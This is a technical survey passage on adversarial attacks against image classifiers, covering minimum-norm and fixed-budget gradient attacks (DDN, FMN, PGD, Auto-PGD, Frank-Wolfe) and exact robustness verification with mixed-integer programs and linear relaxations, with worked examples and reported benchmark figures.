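On an affine classifier with two classes, the first step finds the correct direction, apart from clipping and rounding, and the remaining iterations only adjust the length. On a curved boundary, the gradient usually has a component along the sphere, which turns the perturbation sideways. The turning stops when the perturbation is parallel to the gradient, the same condition that SuperDeepFool imposes by projection. The perturbed input then alternates between the two sides of the boundary as the radius grows and shrinks. One increase and one decrease multiply the radius by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the attack gradually tests smaller perturbations.

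The factor of 5% follows from the number of iterations. On 8-bit images, the smallest change is one colour level in one value, or 1/255. A hundred reductions of 5% shrink the radius from 1 to about 0.006, which is just small enough for such a change to remain after rounding.

DDN uses one gradient per iteration. For 1,000 ImageNet images, 100 iterations took less than ten minutes, compared with more than 35 hours for Carlini and Wagner's attack. DDN's mean perturbation was also smaller (0.38 versus 0.47), although it failed on 0.4% of the images. On MNIST, DDN's perturbations after 100 iterations were within 5% of the size that Carlini and Wagner's attack reached with 54,007 gradients.

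DeepFool had a smaller median perturbation length than DDN in the ImageNet test, 0.27 against 0.32. Rounding may explain this. Each image has 268,203 values, so a perturbation of length 0.3 changes each value by about 0.15 colour levels if spread evenly. DDN's perturbation must still change the classification after rounding to whole levels, while the DeepFool algorithm has no rounding step.

### An adaptive radius for several norms

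Always rescaling the perturbation to the full radius works poorly for ℓ1 and other norms that favour sparse changes, because it hinders the search for a better direction. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduces the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which lets the perturbation lie anywhere inside the ball of radius ε and replaces cross-entropy with the logit margin.

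FMN uses the linear distance formula to set the radius. Until it has found an adversarial example, it sets

ε = ‖δ‖_p + m(x + δ)/‖∇m(x + δ)‖_q,

which is the size of the current perturbation plus the estimated distance still to go. It then takes a gradient step and projects the result into the ball. After the first success, it reduces ε by a small fraction whenever the image is misclassified and increases it by a small fraction whenever the image is correctly classified. These fractions shrink during the run, so the image settles close to the boundary. A bad distance estimate does less damage than in DeepFool, because it sets the permitted size for one iteration and later iterations can still change both the size and the direction.

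In the two-unit example, FMN's first radius is 2/1 = 2. The ball of this radius contains the smallest perturbation, but the gradient still points only along x₁, so if FMN starts from the original image, it ends at the same boundary as DeepFool. FMN can also start from an image of another class and search back along the straight line to the original, which may lead to a different part of the boundary.

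Each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass. Pintor and colleagues found that FMN came within 10% of its final perturbation size after 10 to 30 passes on many networks, but needed 190 passes for ℓ2 and 631 for ℓ1 on the certified MNIST network. They suspect that flat regions and noisy gradients around the original images slow the early steps. On the same network, using the best settings for each image instead of one setting for all of them reduced the median ℓ2 perturbation from 1.56 to 0.94.

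APGD-min applies the same idea to Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD has a fixed budget, so finding the smallest perturbation would otherwise require a separate run for each budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, keep its projected gradient steps but give each image its own radius, starting from the linear estimate. The radius shrinks towards the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far after a success, and grows otherwise.

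APGD-min changes its step size in proportion to the radius. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns to the best adversarial example found so far, so it can recover from a few bad steps. It works for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The ℓ1 version changes only some of the pixels in each step and projects exactly onto the perturbations that satisfy both the ℓ1 limit and the limits on pixel values. Scionis and colleagues ran APGD-min for 500 steps, or 1,000 forward and backward passes. When they built a set of attacks for each norm with a total of 4,000 passes, they gave APGD-min 2,900 for ℓ1 and 3,200 for ℓ∞, but only 1,600 for ℓ2.

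The next table gives the number of gradients per image and the median ℓ2 perturbation that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured for two ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet.

| Attack | Gradients, ordinary network | Size | Gradients, adversarially trained | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 23 | 0.31 | 34 | 1.36 |
| SuperDeepFool | 37 | 0.09 | 49 | 0.80 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 82,667 | 0.21 | 52,000 | 1.17 |
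| ALMA | 100 | 0.10 | 100 | 0.85 |
| DDN | 1,000 | 0.17 | 1,000 | 1.10 |
| FMN | 1,000 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.82 |

The gradient counts for DeepFool and SuperDeepFool are far below the 1,000 class gradients that a full DeepFool step requires on ImageNet. The implementation must have considered only a few competing classes or counted several gradients as one, so the algorithm as written needs more gradients than the table shows.

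### Changing only a few input values

Sparse attacks are designed to change as few input values as possible, however large each change is. The ℓ0 "norm" of the perturbation counts the changed values. It jumps by one whenever a value starts to change and is flat otherwise, so an attack can't use its gradient.

SparseFool adapts DeepFool to sparse perturbations. It runs DeepFool to find a point on the boundary, then uses the gradient there to approximate the boundary as a hyperplane. It changes the input value with the largest gradient entry, and if that value reaches its limit before the image crosses the hyperplane, it moves to the next largest entry. These changes give the ℓ1 solution for an affine classifier with limits on each value, and the errors come from treating the boundary as flat. If the network still predicts the original class, the procedure restarts from the new image. Pintor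 and colleagues describe DeepFool and SparseFool as fast but not competitive in perturbation size.

Carlini and Wagner instead start with all the pixels. They run their ℓ2 attack, identify some pixels that contribute little to the change in the prediction, and freeze those at their original values. Repeating this leaves a small set of pixels that is still enough to change the prediction. The attack can follow a curved boundary, but every round requires another computationally intensive ℓ2 attack, and a pixel frozen too early can't be unfrozen.

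FMN's ℓ0 version is simpler. After each gradient step, it keeps the ε largest changes and sets the rest to zero. With the best settings for each image, it changed a median of 8, 11 and 14 of the 3,072 input values on three CIFAR-10 networks trained for ℓ∞ or ℓ2 robustness. A more recent attack, σ-zero, replaces the count of changed values with a differentiable approximation. Scionis and colleagues' selection procedure gave σ-zero 3,200 of the 4,000 passes in their smallest ℓ0 set.

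The ℓ1 norm also favours a few large changes. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested whether attacks on deep networks depend on them. They kept the total ℓ1 budget and added a limit on the change to each input value. In 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary network, a limit of at most 32/255 preserved a median of 97% of the attack's success. The largest change fell by a median of 80%, and the perturbations spread over nearly three times as many values.

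For FMN on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, a limit of 16/255 lowered the success rate only from 95.98% to 92.29%. The attack had to respect the limit throughout the search. Clipping a finished perturbation instead lowered success by up to 88 percentage points more, because the attack could no longer make up for the clipped change by altering other input values. On these networks, many input values must therefore be nearly as useful to the attacker as the few that an unrestricted ℓ1 attack picks. Adversarially trained networks varied more, and Shirian and colleagues found no single limit that suited them all.

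## Finding the strongest perturbation within a fixed budget

A fixed-budget attack looks for the perturbation of size at most ε that raises the loss most. For an affine class margin, this perturbation is a step of length ε in the steepest direction for the norm, which can be computed from a single gradient.

The loss of a deep network is not a concave function of the perturbation, so it can have many local maxima of different heights. The attacker increases the loss step by step and reaches a local maximum that depends on the starting point. If the network's prediction there is still correct, the attack fails, even if another perturbation within the budget would cause an error.

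### Projected gradient ascent

The standard attack is projected gradient ascent. The field calls it projected gradient descent, or PGD, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. Let S be the set of inputs that differ from the image x by at most ε and have every pixel value between 0 and 1. The attack has four operations:

1. Start at a random point in S, or at x itself.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current point.
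3. Move a distance α in the direction s(g) that raises the linearised loss fastest.
4. Replace the result with the nearest point in S, then go back to the second operation.

The direction s(g) is the vector v of norm 1 that maximizes g·v. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each entry of v can be anything from −1 to 1, so the best choice is the sign of the matching gradient entry. Under an ℓ2 limit, v points in the same direction as g. Under an ℓ1 limit, the absolute values of v's entries sum to 1, so v is nonzero only where the gradient entry is largest in absolute value, and it takes that entry's sign. These directions are the same as in the linear case, with the gradient in place of the weights. The gain per unit step is the gradient's dual norm.

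| Norm | Direction s(g) | Direction for g = (3, −4, 1) | Gain per unit step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | sign(g) | (1, −1, 1) | 8 |
| ℓ2 | g/‖g‖₂ | (0.59, −0.78, 0.20) | 5.10 |
| ℓ1 | The sign of the largest entry, in that position only | (0, −1, 0) | 4 |

The ℓ∞ step is the fast gradient sign method with a length of α instead of ε.

For ℓ∞, clipping each pixel value gives the nearest point in S, because both limits apply to each value separately. For ℓ2, attacks usually shrink the perturbation to length ε and then clip the pixel values. The result satisfies both limits but is not always the nearest point in S.

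### Why ℓ1 is harder

Pixel limits matter much more under an ℓ1 budget. A common budget for CIFAR-10 is ε = 12, but no single pixel value can change by more than 1. The steepest ℓ1 direction changes only one value, so most of a long step would be wasted.

In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) derived the best step when both limits apply. As in SparseFool, the attacker pushes input values to their limits in decreasing order of gradient size, but stops when the budget runs out. For an image with random pixel values, this changes more than 2ε values on average. With ε = 12, that is more than 24 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Such sparse steps make slow progress, so their attack, ℓ1-APGD, starts by changing a fifth of all values at each step. It later makes the steps sparser, based on how many values the best perturbation so far has changed.

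Earlier attacks projected the perturbation onto the ℓ1 ball and then clipped the pixel values to [0, 1], which can waste much of the budget. Suppose x = (0.9, 0.5), the budget is 0.6, and a step has produced the perturbation (0.8, 0.3). Projection onto the ball gives (0.55, 0.05). The first pixel can rise by only 0.1, so clipping leaves (0.1, 0.05), which uses a quarter of the budget. The nearest perturbation that satisfies both limits is (0.1, 0.3). Croce and Hein showed that finding this point takes essentially no longer than projecting onto the ball alone, and that using it made almost every attack they tried stronger.

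With 100 steps, ℓ1-APGD gave the lowest robust accuracy of the compared attacks on 11 of 12 CIFAR-10 models. On the remaining model, which masks its gradients, ℓ1-APGD reduced robust accuracy only to 41.4%, while the gradient-free Square Attack reduced it to 20.2%.

Even this attack misses some errors. Shirian and colleagues ran it on an ImageNet vision transformer with and without an extra limit on the change to each input value. Its success rate was 63.50% without the extra limit and 67.25% with a limit of 4/255. Every perturbation allowed under the extra limit is also allowed without it, so the search without it must have missed errors for at least 3.75% of the images.

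### Step size and number of steps

An ℓ∞ step changes every input value by exactly α, unless the value's gradient is zero or it runs into a limit. Away from the limits, each value therefore stays on a grid with spacing α. Suppose the input is one number and the margin is

m(δ) = 4|δ − 0.36| − 0.1,

so the errors lie between 0.335 and 0.385. With α = 0.25 and a start at 0, the attack moves to 0.25, then to 0.5, and then back and forth between the two. The margin is 0.34 at one point and 0.46 at the other, and a thousand more steps would change nothing. Halving the step at the better point takes the attack to 0.375, where the prediction is wrong.

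Small steps throughout give a finer grid, but the attack may run out of steps before using the full budget. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*) had this problem when attacking a small network that detects malicious traffic. They averaged the network's accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30 standard deviations of each feature, and took ten steps at every budget.

| Attack | Furthest a feature can move | Average accuracy |
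|---|---|---|
| Ten steps of 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| Ten steps of 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| Ten steps of 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| One full step (FGSM) | The whole budget | 0.713 |
| Ten steps of 0.05 | The whole budget | 0.679 |
| Ten steps of 0.10 | The whole budget | 0.674 |

How far each attack moved the input explains the table better than clipping at small budgets, which Rajhans and Khawarev blame for the weak results. Clipping leaves a feature at its limit, which is exactly where FGSM puts it. The three attacks that did worse than FGSM could not move the input far enough to reach the larger budgets, and the two that could did better than FGSM.

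They recommend a step of ε divided by the number of steps. With steps that small, an attack starting from the original input reaches the limit only on its last step, and only if the gradient's sign never changes. An attack that starts from a random point may have to cross the whole allowed range, a distance of 2ε, and needs extra steps to correct its course. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) tests robustness with more typical settings, 20 steps of 0.25ε, which allow the attack to travel up to 5ε.

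### How Auto-PGD sets its step

Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls, so the user chooses only the number of steps. Croce and Hein designed it after finding that attacks with a fixed step size stop improving early, which makes the number of steps a poor guide to an attack's strength.

APGD's first step has length 2ε. Under an ℓ∞ budget, that is enough to move any value from one limit to the other, so after projection every value with a nonzero gradient is at a limit. The first step therefore produces the perturbation that maximizes the linear approximation of the loss at the starting point, and later steps correct it.

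At fixed checkpoints, APGD decides whether to halve the step. For a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step in either of two cases:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective.
- The best value found so far has not improved since the last checkpoint, and APGD did not halve the step there.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best point it has found. Eight halvings would reduce the step from 2ε to ε/128. For ε = 8/255, the step would fall from 16 colour levels to 1/16 of a level. The attack explores the allowed set during the long first phase and refines the best candidate during the shorter later ones. A run with more steps also explores for longer, so its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher.

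APGD adds momentum as well. If z is the point that an ordinary projected step would reach, the attack moves to

xᵢ + 0.75(z − xᵢ) + 0.25(xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)

and projects again. The last term repeats a quarter of the previous move. It damps zigzags when successive gradients disagree, which is most useful while the steps are large, but it can also carry the attack past a maximum.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six fixed-step attacks, which combined three step sizes with and without momentum. On 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the logit margin and 35 with DLR. The strongest fixed setting was usually a step of ε/4 with momentum. The models' average robust accuracy under this attack was 54.84%, 50.42% and 50.47% for the three losses, only 0.8 to 1.9 points higher than under APGD. Switching from cross-entropy to either of the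 other losses made a larger difference than switching to APGD. APGD lost mainly on models with masked gradients, where a constant step of 2ε worked best, presumably because long jumps depend less on an accurate local gradient.

### What the first restarts seemed to show

Attackers usually deal with local maxima by using restarts. They run the whole attack from several random points and count an image as misclassified if any run succeeds. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used restarts to study how much the starting point matters.

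Mądry and colleagues ran the projected gradient attack from 100,000 random starting points in the ε-ball around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at maxima about as far apart as random points in the ball, but the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better maxima, so a network robust to projected gradient attacks would be robust to all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist, but argued that gradient methods would have trouble finding them.

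*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* showed that restarting an attack from different points could matter. On its adversarially trained MNIST network, a 100-step attack reduced accuracy to 91.8% with one start and to 89.3% with 20. Runs that end with similar losses can still produce different predictions if those losses are close to the value at which the prediction changes.

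The conjecture held approximately for the released networks. AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network from 47.04% to 44.04%, and that of the MNIST network from 89.62% to 88.50%. On MNIST, though, Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, found errors that the gradient attacks missed. It lowered accuracy to 88.56% on its own, while both versions of APGD lowered it only to 90.57%.

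The reassurance did not carry over to other defences. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested two that add a penalty on the logits during training. The tests used 1,000 MNIST images and a budget of 76.5 on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Training | 40 steps of 2.55 | 200 steps of 50 | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
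| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The penalties left the loss with many local maxima around the images. When Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final losses of 10,000 runs on a single image, they found cases in which only a good starting point led to an error. A few restarts would usually miss such a point. If one run in a thousand succeeds, 20 independent runs have only a 2% chance of finding the error, while 10,000 runs will almost certainly find it.

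Some of the apparent gain from restarts can come from how researchers count successes. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares transformers that use different attention mechanisms. Three random starts per image raised the attack's success rate above the paper's earlier figures, but those were averages over separate runs. Counting an image as a success if any run succeeds gives a higher rate than averaging the runs, even when the individual runs are no stronger. The ranking of the mechanisms stayed the same.

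### Better starting points

Random starts are less varied than they look, because random noise hardly changes a nearly affine score. If a network is close to linear around the image, its logits will be almost the same at every random start.

Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, measured how far apart the logits of different random starts were on a robust CIFAR-10 network. For uniform random starts, the average distance was only 0.38. Their method, output-diversified initialisation, draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class, then takes two gradient steps that increase the weighted sum of the logits. This raised the average distance to 6.41. Two ordinary attack steps gave only 0.43, so the variety comes from the random weights.

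Tashiro and colleagues then compared the two kinds of start with 20 restarts, keeping computation equal by deducting the two extra steps from the attack's step limit. Accuracy fell from 46.06% to 44.45% on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, from 43.5% to 42.3% on an ImageNet network, and from 90.31% to 90.21% on MNIST. A tuned version reached 44.00% on the CIFAR-10 network with 3,000 gradients per image, while MultiTargeted, which attacks each rival class in turn, had needed 180,000 to reach 44.03%.

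An attack can also diversify its search within a single run. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) introduces ACG, which combines the current gradient with earlier search directions and steps along the signs of the result. ACG had a higher success rate than APGD on all but one of the models tested, and on many of them ACG with one start beat APGD with five. ACG often switched rival classes during the search, while APGD rarely did, which fits the earlier finding that an untargeted attack can get stuck on the leading rival. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) notes that diversifying within a run saves time, since MultiTargeted and output-diversified starts both rely on restarts for diversity.

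### Frank-Wolfe attacks

Frank-Wolfe methods keep the perturbation inside the norm ball without projecting it. At each step, they compute the perturbation that would be best if the loss were affine, which is ε s(g), and move part of the way towards it:

δₖ₊₁ = (1 − γₖ)δₖ + γₖ ε s(gₖ), with γₖ = 2/(k + 2) and k starting at 0.

Both points lie in the ball, which is convex, so their weighted average does too. Since γ₀ = 1, the first step is the complete linear attack. Each later step averages in the solution to the problem linearized at the current point. After ten steps, the latest solution has a weight of 18% and the first has 2%.

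Under an ℓ1 budget, each of these solutions changes a single input value, so ten steps can change at most ten values. *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) tested this on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-56 with 94.37% clean accuracy and an ℓ1 budget of 64/255. Ten Frank-Wolfe steps lowered accuracy to 92.08% and changed 2.78 values on average, while ten projected gradient steps lowered it only to 94.19% and changed 2,957. Adding momentum made almost no difference (92.13%), and neither did "away steps" (92.10%), which reduce the weight of poor earlier solutions.

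The projected gradient attack in this comparison was very weak. It spread a total change of 0.25 over nearly every value in the image, so it can't have been using the sparse ℓ1 direction. Results for logistic regression, an affine classifier, on MNIST with a budget of 0.5 confirm the problem. One Frank-Wolfe step lowered accuracy from 92.68% to 87.22%, and three steps lowered it by only 0.01 points more, as expected when the linear solution is nearly exact. Three projected gradient steps lowered accuracy only to 92.63%. The experiments therefore show the value of the right ℓ1 direction, which a projected attack can use just as well.

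Most of the difference in speed must come from the implementations, since avoiding projection doesn't explain it either. On the ResNet, one Frank-Wolfe step took 1.27 milliseconds per image, while FGSM took 154 milliseconds even though it needs no ℓ1 projection.

Korotkova and Katrutsa did not compare their attacks with ℓ1-APGD, and their budget was about 1/48 of the usual 12. Their formulation also omits the pixel limits. An attacker could include them by replacing ε s(g) with Croce and Hein's joint step, which solves the same linear problem under both the budget and the pixel limits.

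### Relaxing the budget for part of the run

An attack may find a better perturbation if it can temporarily exceed the budget and return to it before the end. ℓ1-APGD does this by running the first 30% of its steps with a limit of 3ε, the next 30% with 2ε and the last 40% with ε, projecting the perturbation each time the limit shrinks. Croce and Hein reason that the best perturbations probably lie on low-dimensional faces of the ℓ1 ball, which an attack may take many steps to reach. The same points lie in the interior of a larger ball.

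The Constraint Relaxation attack applies the idea repeatedly under an ℓ∞ budget. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, run up to 150 steps against each of a few leading rivals, in intervals of 30. The step size α is ε/2 in the first interval and halves in each later one. Within an interval, the limit on the perturbation follows a fixed pattern:

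- For the first ten steps it is ε + α.
- It then returns to ε, except for one step two thirds of the way through, when it drops to ε − α. This pulls the values back from the edge and acts as a partial restart.

After every step, the attack clips a copy of the image to the real budget and checks the prediction on that copy, so only perturbations within that budget count as successes.

The attack gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 models from a public robustness leaderboard. On average, it used 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes. The reductions in accuracy were small. Robust accuracy fell from 73.71% to 73.59% for the top CIFAR-10 model, and the largest difference among the 50 models listed in the paper was 0.71 percentage points.

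Relaxation accounts for little of the saving in computation. When Pan and colleagues removed it and changed nothing else, robust accuracy rose by only 0.12 to 0.27 points on six leading models. On the three CIFAR-10 models among them, the attack without relaxation came within 0.04 points of AutoAttack. The rest of the design, which follows the margin against a few chosen rival classes, stops at the first error, and restarts only on images that came close to an error, was therefore already about as strong as the full AutoAttack suite.

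AutoAttack also uses most of its forward passes on Square Attack, which inflates its total in the comparison. On one CIFAR-10 model, targeted APGD alone reached 67.78% with 649 forward and 642 backward passes per image. The Constraint Relaxation attack reached 67.55% with 104 forward and 62 backward passes, about a sixth and a tenth as many.

The attack by Pan and colleagues does find some errors that repeating the older attacks misses. They took 18 images on which their attack had succeeded against this model and AutoAttack had failed, then ran AutoAttack on each image with 100 random seeds. AutoAttack failed every time on ten of the images and succeeded in 5% to 47% of runs on the other eight.

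## Solving the problem exactly, one linear region at a time

On a ReLU network, the linear attack is exact as long as the perturbed input stays in the same activation region. An attacker can ensure this by adding the inequalities that define the region as constraints. Solving the constrained problem in every region and taking the smallest perturbation found gives the true minimum, whatever the starting point.

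Croce and Hein (2018) write out these inequalities in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*. Within a region, the input to each hidden unit is an affine function of x, which must be at least zero if the unit is on and at most zero if it is off. A network with N hidden units thus has N linear inequalities per region, plus the limits on pixel values. For each rival class, the attacker minimises ‖δ‖ subject to these constraints and the condition that the rival's score is at least the correct class's. This is a quadratic program for ℓ2 and a linear program for ℓ1 and ℓ∞, and standard solvers find the exact minimum of both.

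### Every pattern of a two-unit network

The network on which DeepFool returned too long a perturbation is small enough for this method. Its score is

f(x) = 3 − ReLU(x₁) − 2 ReLU(x₂ − 1),

and the attack starts from (1, 0), where the score is 2. Two units have four on/off patterns.

| First unit | Second unit | Region | Score in the region | Nearest boundary point | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
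| On | On | x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 1 | 5 − x₁ − 2x₂ | (1.8, 1.6) | √3.2 ≈ 1.79 |
| On | Off | x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≤ 1 | 3 − x₁ | (3, 0) | 2 |
| Off | On | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≥ 1 | 5 − 2x₂ | (0, 2.5) | √7.25 ≈ 2.69 |
| Off | Off | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 1 | 3 | None | None |

With both units on, the affine function 5 − x₁ − 2x₂ equals 4 at (1, 0), which lies outside the region. Its gradient has length √5, so the projection has length 4/√5 and ends at (1.8, 1.6). This point satisfies both inequalities, so it is a real boundary point of the network.

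With only the second unit on, the plain projection would end at (1, 2.5), where the first unit is also on. The inequality x₁ ≤ 0 moves the answer to (0, 2.5). With both units off, the score is constant, so there is no boundary. The smallest perturbation therefore has length 1.79. DeepFool's answer, (3, 0), is the best point in the region where the method started.

### Why nobody can check every region

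A network with n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many patterns in a deep network describe empty regions, but the remaining regions can still be too many to check. A single layer of 50 units on a 784-pixel image can produce all 2⁵⁰ patterns if its weight vectors are linearly independent and pixel values are unbounded. Checking them all at a thousand regions per second would take about 36,000 years.

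Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. Unless P = NP, which is considered unlikely, no algorithm can answer every such question in time polynomial in the network's size.

Their proof turns a logic problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each made of three statements of the form "variable j is true" or "variable j is false". The problem is to decide whether some choice of values makes at least one statement true in every clause. Let xⱼ be 1 if variable j is true and 0 if it is false. The statement "variable j is true" then has value xⱼ, and "variable j is false" has value 1 − xⱼ. If a clause's three statements have values q₁, q₂ and q₃, then ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) is 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails.

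The construction also has to exclude inputs between 0 and 1. The condition printed in *Reluplex* for this purpose is true of every input in that range, so it excludes nothing, but the proof is easy to repair. Take the score

f(x) = Σ ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) + Σⱼ (1 − 2 ReLU(xⱼ − ½) − 2 ReLU(½ − xⱼ)),

where the first sum runs over the clauses. Each term of the second sum is zero when xⱼ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Within the cube where every xⱼ lies between 0 and 1, the score is therefore zero at the solutions of the formula and positive everywhere else. This cube is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around its centre. An algorithm that could always tell whether an ℓ∞ perturbation of a given size reaches the decision boundary could therefore solve 3-SAT.

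NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many instances are much easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest between programs that try to settle such questions. In one test, four programs solved all 100 instances, which were random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables each, encoded as ReLU networks.

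### Sampling regions near a known adversarial example

Croce and Hein's attack solves the problem exactly in a small sample of regions. It starts from an adversarial example that DeepFool found, draws random points around it and solves the quadratic program in each point's region. Whenever this gives a shorter perturbation, the search continues from there. The attack also searches around perturbations up to 1.5 times as long as the best one, so that it doesn't settle in one area too early. With the published settings, it checks at most 1,531 regions per image.

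Moving systematically from each region to its neighbours would not work. The best point in a region usually lies where many of its faces meet, so there are too many neighbours to check.

In the two-unit example, sampling soon corrects DeepFool's mistake. The attack samples points around (3, 0) by drawing a random direction and a random radius, which is initially at most 2, the length of the current perturbation. About one sample in eight lands where x₂ exceeds 1, and the quadratic program for that region returns (1.8, 1.6).

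Croce and Hein compared the length of the ℓ2 perturbations found by several attacks with the smallest possible length on two small MNIST networks, one with 50 hidden units and one with 65. The table gives each attack's length divided by the minimum, over 50 images.

| Attack | 50 units, mean | 50 units, worst | 65 units, mean | 65 units, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 1.12 | 1.61 | 1.14 | 1.60 |
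| L-BFGS penalty method | 1.27 | 2.29 | 1.02 | 1.35 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.03 | 1.45 | 1.07 | 1.45 |
| Region sampling | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Carlini and Wagner's attack found perturbations close to the minimum length on average, but on one image its perturbation was 45% longer than the minimum. Such errors matter when a tester wants to know whether a particular input is safe.

*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) extended the method to networks with up to 2.8 million units. For a CIFAR-10 image, the inequalities of a network that size would fill a matrix of about 8.6 billion numbers. The solver avoids building this matrix by using forward and backward passes through the network to compute only the matrix's products with vectors. It also keeps a lower bound on the length of the shortest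 adversarial perturbation in the current region, and leaves the region once this bound exceeds the shortest length found so far.

The largest difference appeared on an MNIST network trained with ℓ∞ adversarial training. With an ℓ2 budget of 2, the network kept 91.8% accuracy under DeepFool, 64.4% under Carlini and Wagner's attack, 53.6% under projected gradient descent with 10,000 starts, and 3.2% under region sampling. Part of region sampling's advantage may come from better starting points. The 2019 version begins with training images from five rival classes and moves each towards the original until it reaches the boundary, while the other attacks begin at the original image or at random points around it. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack was slightly stronger on average.

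### One integer variable per undecided unit

Unlike sampling, a mixed-integer program can prove that no shorter perturbation exists. It describes all the linear regions at once, so a solver can rule out large groups of them together.

Let z be the input to a ReLU unit and y its output, and suppose that z lies between l and u for every perturbation within the budget. If l is at least zero, the unit is always on and y = z. If u is at most zero, the unit is always off and y = 0. Only a unit with l < 0 < u is undecided. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe such a unit with one extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

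y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. In each case the remaining inequalities hold automatically, because z lies between l and u.

The number of undecided units depends on the budget. In the two-unit example, an ℓ∞ budget of 1 keeps x₁ at or above 0 and x₂ at or below 1. The first unit is therefore always on and the second always off, and the score can't fall below 1. The linear certificate holds across the whole budget, so no integer variables are needed.

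The number of undecided units affects solving time much more than the total number of units. Tjeng and colleagues tested two MNIST networks with the same architecture of 4,804 units and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The first, trained in a way that keeps such bounds tight, had 121 undecided units on average and took 3.5 seconds per image. The second, trained with ordinary adversarial training, had 546 undecided units and took 136 seconds. Good bounds are also worth computing. When they computed l and u for all possible images instead of only those within the budget, the average time for the first network rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

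For the first network, the program determined whether an attack within the budget could succeed on each test image, so the network's robust accuracy is known exactly. At a budget of 0.1, projected gradient descent overestimated this figure by 0.27 percentage points. For a network of the same design trained for a budget of 0.4, the overestimate was 9.76 points.

### A lower bound from a relaxed unit

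A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, and relaxation gives a lower bound. If a may take any value from 0 to 1, the four inequalities reduce to

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These constraints describe a triangle in the plane of z and y that contains the bent line of the ReLU, along with pairs that the unit can't produce. The relaxed network therefore allows every behaviour of the real one and some others, so if it has no error within the budget, neither does the real network.

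Take the second unit of the example, with an ℓ2 budget of 1.4. Its input is z = x₂ − 1, which lies between −2.4 and 0.4. The upper edge of the triangle is

y ≤ 0.4(z + 2.4)/2.8 = (z + 2.4)/7.

At the original input, z is −1 and the unit's output is 0, but the relaxation allows anything up to 0.2. The same calculation for the first unit, whose input lies between −0.4 and 2.4, gives an upper edge of 6(x₁ + 0.4)/7. Both outputs lower the score, so substituting the upper edges gives an affine lower bound:

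f(x) ≥ 2.26 − (6x₁ + 2x₂)/7.

This bound equals 1.4 at (1, 0), and its gradient has length √40/7, or about 0.90. Within a distance of 1.4, the bound can therefore fall by at most 1.26, so the score stays above 0.13 and no perturbation of length 1.4 or less changes the prediction.

Repeating the calculation for other budgets gives a guarantee up to 1.46, and DeepFool's perturbation gives an upper bound of 2. The true distance is 1.79, so the two methods' errors are similar in size here: the guarantee is 0.33 too low and DeepFool's bound is 0.21 too high.

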